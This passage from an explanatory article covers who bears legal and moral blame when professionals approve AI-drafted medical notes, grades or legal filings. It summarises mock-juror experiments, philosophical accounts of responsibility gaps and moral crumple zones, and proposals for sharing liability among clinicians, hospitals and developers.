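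Malpractice insurance would normally cover the rheumatologist's negligence unless her policy excluded claims involving AI. Insurers also try to influence how physicians use these tools. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, warns that scribes which suggest diagnoses or identify drug interactions carry additional risk. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from the nurses' insurance provider NSO, lists time pressure and the opportunity to catch an error among the factors in assessing liability risk. By those criteria, the same scribe is a worse risk in a clinic that allows 30 seconds per note than in one that allows three minutes.

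### How few cases there are

No court appears to have published a decision in a malpractice case about an AI scribe's note that a physician signed unchanged. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying that involved physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. Much of that software was not AI in the current sense, so these decisions are only analogies for a case about an AI scribe.

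Patients may have been harmed or complained despite the lack of decisions. Most malpractice claims settle before judgment, and a case over a note from 2025 could easily take several years to reach one. A patient may also never learn that AI drafted the note.

One pending case concerns AI advice that no professional reviewed. A Florida pastor, Scott Winters, is suing OpenAI, alleging that he relied on ChatGPT for medical guidance, delayed seeking care and nearly died, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The company can't argue that a physician should have caught the error, so even a clear ruling would leave open how courts will treat an AI-drafted note signed by a physician.

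### Challenging a grade

A student who receives a wrong AI-assisted grade will usually appeal to the school or university, and is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the AI company. The EU Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not a low grade. American strict product liability likewise concerns physical harm. For the same reason, a client who loses a lawsuit because of invented citations would normally have to sue the lawyer.

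California's Education Code makes a public school teacher's grade final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. If an AI system counts four correct answers as three and the teacher approves the result, the student can reasonably call it a mechanical mistake. A harsh essay mark is harder to challenge, because the teacher has adopted the AI's opinion. The student might argue that a grade approved without review was never the teacher's own, but this appears to be untested.

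American courts rarely overturn academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges should not overturn one unless it departs so far from academic norms that the person responsible evidently didn't exercise professional judgment. The case concerned a student's dismissal from a degree programme and long predates AI grading. Still, a log of a professor approving 80 essay grades in two minutes would be unusually direct evidence that the professor didn't exercise professional judgment.

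In England and Wales, the independent body that handles student complaints can't overrule academic judgment, but it can examine whether a university followed its own procedures. A student may therefore do better arguing that the marking rules required a person to read the essay than that the essay deserved a higher mark. If nobody meaningfully reviewed a grade with significant consequences, the student can also use the UK's data protection rights on automated decisions.

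The student usually wants a correct grade more than compensation. The second marker should grade the work without seeing the first mark, because teachers in the Greek experiment only partly corrected the wrong mark they saw.

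## How do people divide blame between the expert and the AI, and is the division fair?

Mock jurors, members of the public who judge an invented lawsuit, tend to see physicians who follow an AI system's advice as more reasonable than physicians who reject it. They are hardest on radiologists who miss something the AI had flagged. Ethicists disagree about how much blame the professional deserves. A fair answer seems to depend on what they knew about the system's errors and whether they had time to check and could refuse.

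### The same dose, with and without the AI's backing

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). Her physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The experiment ran in March 2020, and the analysis covered 1,356 people.

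In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI recommended | Physician gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
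|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

These are average ratings, not shares of jurors, and a higher number means less blame. The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

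In 2020, either dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. The standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than the unusual one, so the AI's recommendation affected scores more than standard practice did. By 2023, the two differences among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but the effect of the AI's recommendation was only about a third as large as before.

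A physician whose AI system recommends standard care has a clear legal reason to accept. When the system recommends something unusual, the physician gains little legally by giving the standard dose instead. Acceptance scored slightly higher than rejection in a 2020 study, and a later study found no significant difference in any group. Legal scholars had expected juries to punish departures from standard care regardless of what the AI recommended.

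These ratings probably overstate the incentive to follow the AI. Because the patient was always harmed, a physician who rejected the advice had always rejected advice that turned out to be right. In practice, a physician who rejects bad advice often prevents the harm, so nobody sues. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a physician's legal risk also depends on how likely each treatment is to cause harm.

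### Missing what the AI flagged

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two stories about radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed an abnormality in the chest. Each story had five versions, with different information about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives results for four versions of the brain bleed story.

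| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About one-third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | Nearly 75% |

People blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed slightly less when the AI also missed it, and much more when the AI found it. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is almost always right, which would explain why learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient.

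The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected participants' verdicts, using a case in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the preprint's counts put the increase at about 41%.

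The patient suffered the same brain damage with or without the second reading. Jurors evidently gave the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. A hospital could therefore introduce double reading for legal protection even if the practice caught few extra errors.

These results also give radiologists a reason to act on flags they believe are wrong. Suppose an AI system flags possible brain bleeds on 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and she is right about 98. Ordering another test for all 100 patients would catch two bleeds and spare her two possible lawsuits, but 98 patients would have an unnecessary test. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but fear of a jury could lead her to do the same for minor findings. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News that this caution causes patients anxiety and leads to further tests.

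A radiologist could record her own reading first, then write down why she disagrees with the AI. The researchers recommend careful documentation, according to AJMC (2026), but their experiment tested a second reading, so we don't yet know whether writing down a reason helps.

None of these stories involves a professional who adopts a wrong output without reading it. Jurors gave a lot of credit for a second reading, so they might be much less forgiving of a physician who signed a note after six seconds.

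### Where does the AI's share of the blame go?

The participants in these experiments judged only the physician. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the AI's user, the company deploying it and the AI system itself. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, such as an AI system deleting a company's data. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

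The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had started with the same division for one accident: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which lowered the company's share even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned.

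In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the user or the victim ended up with some of the AI's share. All 71 put extra blame on them only if the company should have absorbed that whole share. If everyone's original share should instead grow in proportion, only 26 of 95 answers (27%) put extra blame on the user or victim. The users in these stories weren't professionals reviewing a draft, so the experiment can't show how much of a scribe's blame would fall on a physician.

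Some evidence from medicine suggests that people look for a human to blame. In a preprint summarised by UCSF's *CODEX Digest* (2026), 652 US and British adults who read about a delayed diagnosis assigned less responsibility when AI had acted alone than when physicians were involved. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that in surveys the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. Each group may be partly protecting its own interests.

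Following an AI's advice may also shift slightly less blame to the adviser than following a person's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people judging someone who had followed advice assigned very slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The experiment concerned selfish and generous choices, not professional work.

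### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that no programmer wrote, so its maker and operator may both be unable to foresee its behaviour. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, neither is then responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap in responsibility.

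His argument is weaker for drafts than for machines that act on their own. Nobody can predict which word an AI scribe will get wrong, but the physician can read the note before signing it. There is nearly always someone to blame, but it is harder to decide whether that is the right person.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the division is often unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice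 at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

A physician who reviews AI notes all day could be in a similar position. She writes fewer notes herself and sees few serious errors, but must still catch them. The comparison has limits, because the pilots had minutes in an emergency, while a physician can usually leave a note until later.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues describe the legal counterpart, which they call a "liability sink". They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from the rest of a machine. They criticise arrangements in which the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician does little more than sense-check it, yet remains legally accountable for the decision. They would prefer systems that give clinicians and patients information to discuss together.

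Moral blame and liability can fall on different people. If a hospital's insurer pays the compensation, an employed physician isn't much of a liability sink, but she can still be a moral crumple zone if the hospital investigates and blames her.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out what would make human responsibility for such systems fair in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and they propose two conditions:

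- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A physician's signature alone doesn't satisfy either the tracking or the tracing condition. If an AI scribe writes 50 mg when she says "fifteen", it fails the tracking condition because the draft doesn't follow what she decided. Tracing might lead to someone else. If an engineer at the company knows that the scribe confuses the two numbers and the physician has never heard of the problem, the engineer is in a better position to answer for the error.

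### Why hold the reviewer responsible?

Many clinicians accept that final responsibility is theirs. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study of cancer care, one participant said a wrong interpretation is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Patients in the focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted a physician behind every decision. A professional who agrees to review drafts, and whose patients rely on that review, can't reasonably treat it as a formality.

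Reviewers are also often best placed to catch the error. The rheumatologist knows what dose she chose, and neither the hospital nor the developer was present for the decision. The argument is weaker for an image classifier, because a radiologist may be unable to check its predictions.

The third argument is that professionals would check less carefully if they shared the blame. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a similar claim with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis. The groups of 24 differed in what the software told them about responsibility.

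| What physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility reminders appear when the physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Physicians who shared responsibility did about ten points worse than those with full responsibility, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). They also did worse than the control group, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, perhaps because the control group already assumed they were.

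Physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminders may have made physicians think harder about which diagnosis was right, but the study didn't measure how carefully they checked, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. The study is modest evidence that sharing responsibility can make people less careful, and it suggests that a well-timed reminder helps more than extra blame.

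### Knowledge, time and the power to refuse

Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the case. It is fair to blame a reviewer for an error if they knew, or should have known, how the system fails, had time to check the draft, and could have rejected it.

Steven Howe, the lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, met all three conditions, so blaming him doesn't make him a crumple zone. Courts had been warning lawyers about invented quotations since 2023, he spent six hours on the first draft, and nobody forced him to file it.

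The rheumatologist with 30 seconds for each note is a harder case. She probably knows that AI scribes make mistakes, but she may not know that hers confuses "fifteen" with "fifty". If the developer knew and didn't tell users, it deserves much of the blame. Her schedule also leaves no time for a full review, which is a better excuse for missing a detail deep in the patient's history than for missing the most dangerous number in the note.

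Professionals who are formally allowed to reject an AI's recommendation can also have less freedom to do so in practice. Hospitals usually choose the software, and one respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought hospitals should be responsible for that reason. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. Bernstein's results suggest that they were right to worry, because a jury may judge them more harshly if they don't follow the AI.

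Even when all three conditions hold, a missed error doesn't prove carelessness, because trained experts miss some of the errors they are trying to find. A fair investigation would look at the result and also at what the reviewer did, such as whether she opened the recording or compared the medication list.

Different parties can also hold different parts of the responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, separates legal liability from the clinician's duty to review, the hospital's duty to monitor and the vendor's duty to provide accurate software. The rheumatologist should probably explain the error to the patient and correct the record even if the hospital or developer ought to pay.

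### Proposals for sharing liability

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a hospital in Shenzhen that divides liability by the cause of the error. Developers are liable for harm from proven design flaws, insufficient training data or errors they failed to fix after being notified. The hospital is responsible for training, maintenance and audit logs. Clinicians are liable if they skip the mandatory checks or override a correct recommendation. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong, a panel that includes independent experts divides the liability.

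The rule on overrides seems unfair because it makes a clinician liable for rejecting advice that turned out to be right, even if rejecting it was reasonable at the time. The mock-juror experiments suggest that clinicians already have an incentive to follow the AI, and this rule would strengthen it.

A second proposal divides liability by how the system is used. According to *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, Abràmoff and colleagues would hold developers liable when clinicians use the software properly, but clinicians liable when it only assists them. But a developer can call almost any product assistive by requiring a clinician's signature.

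Nguyen and colleagues discuss treating an AI system like an employee, so that the organisation deploying it takes on the AI's whole share of the fault. They also suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Under that rule, a victim can collect full compensation from any one defendant at fault.

Suppose a court awards $1 million and assigns 80% of the fault to a bankrupt developer and 20% to a physician. If each pays only their own share, the patient receives only the physician's $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the physician or her insurer owes the full $1 million. This rule protects patients well, but it could turn an insured physician into the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues fear.

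| Proposal | Facts that would favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by cause | Logs and recordings show whether the software or a skipped check caused the harm | The developer controls much of the evidence |
| Clinician pays for assistive tools, developer for autonomous ones | Reviewers can judge the output independently and have time to do so | Developers label tools as assistive to avoid liability |
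| Deploying organisation takes the AI's share | It chose the system and set the workload | Reviewers check less carefully |
| Joint and several liability | One defendant can't pay | A slightly careless defendant pays for everyone |

For AI scribes in busy clinics, there is a good case for making the hospital pay for errors, since it controls both the software and the schedule. This could lead physicians to check drafts less carefully, which is a real risk but may be manageable. If 5% of drafts contain an error and physicians missed 50% of those errors instead of 40%, 25 notes in every 1,000 would carry an error instead of 20. But the hospital would also have more reason to give physicians time to find errors, which could lower the miss rate again. No published study appears to have measured both effects.
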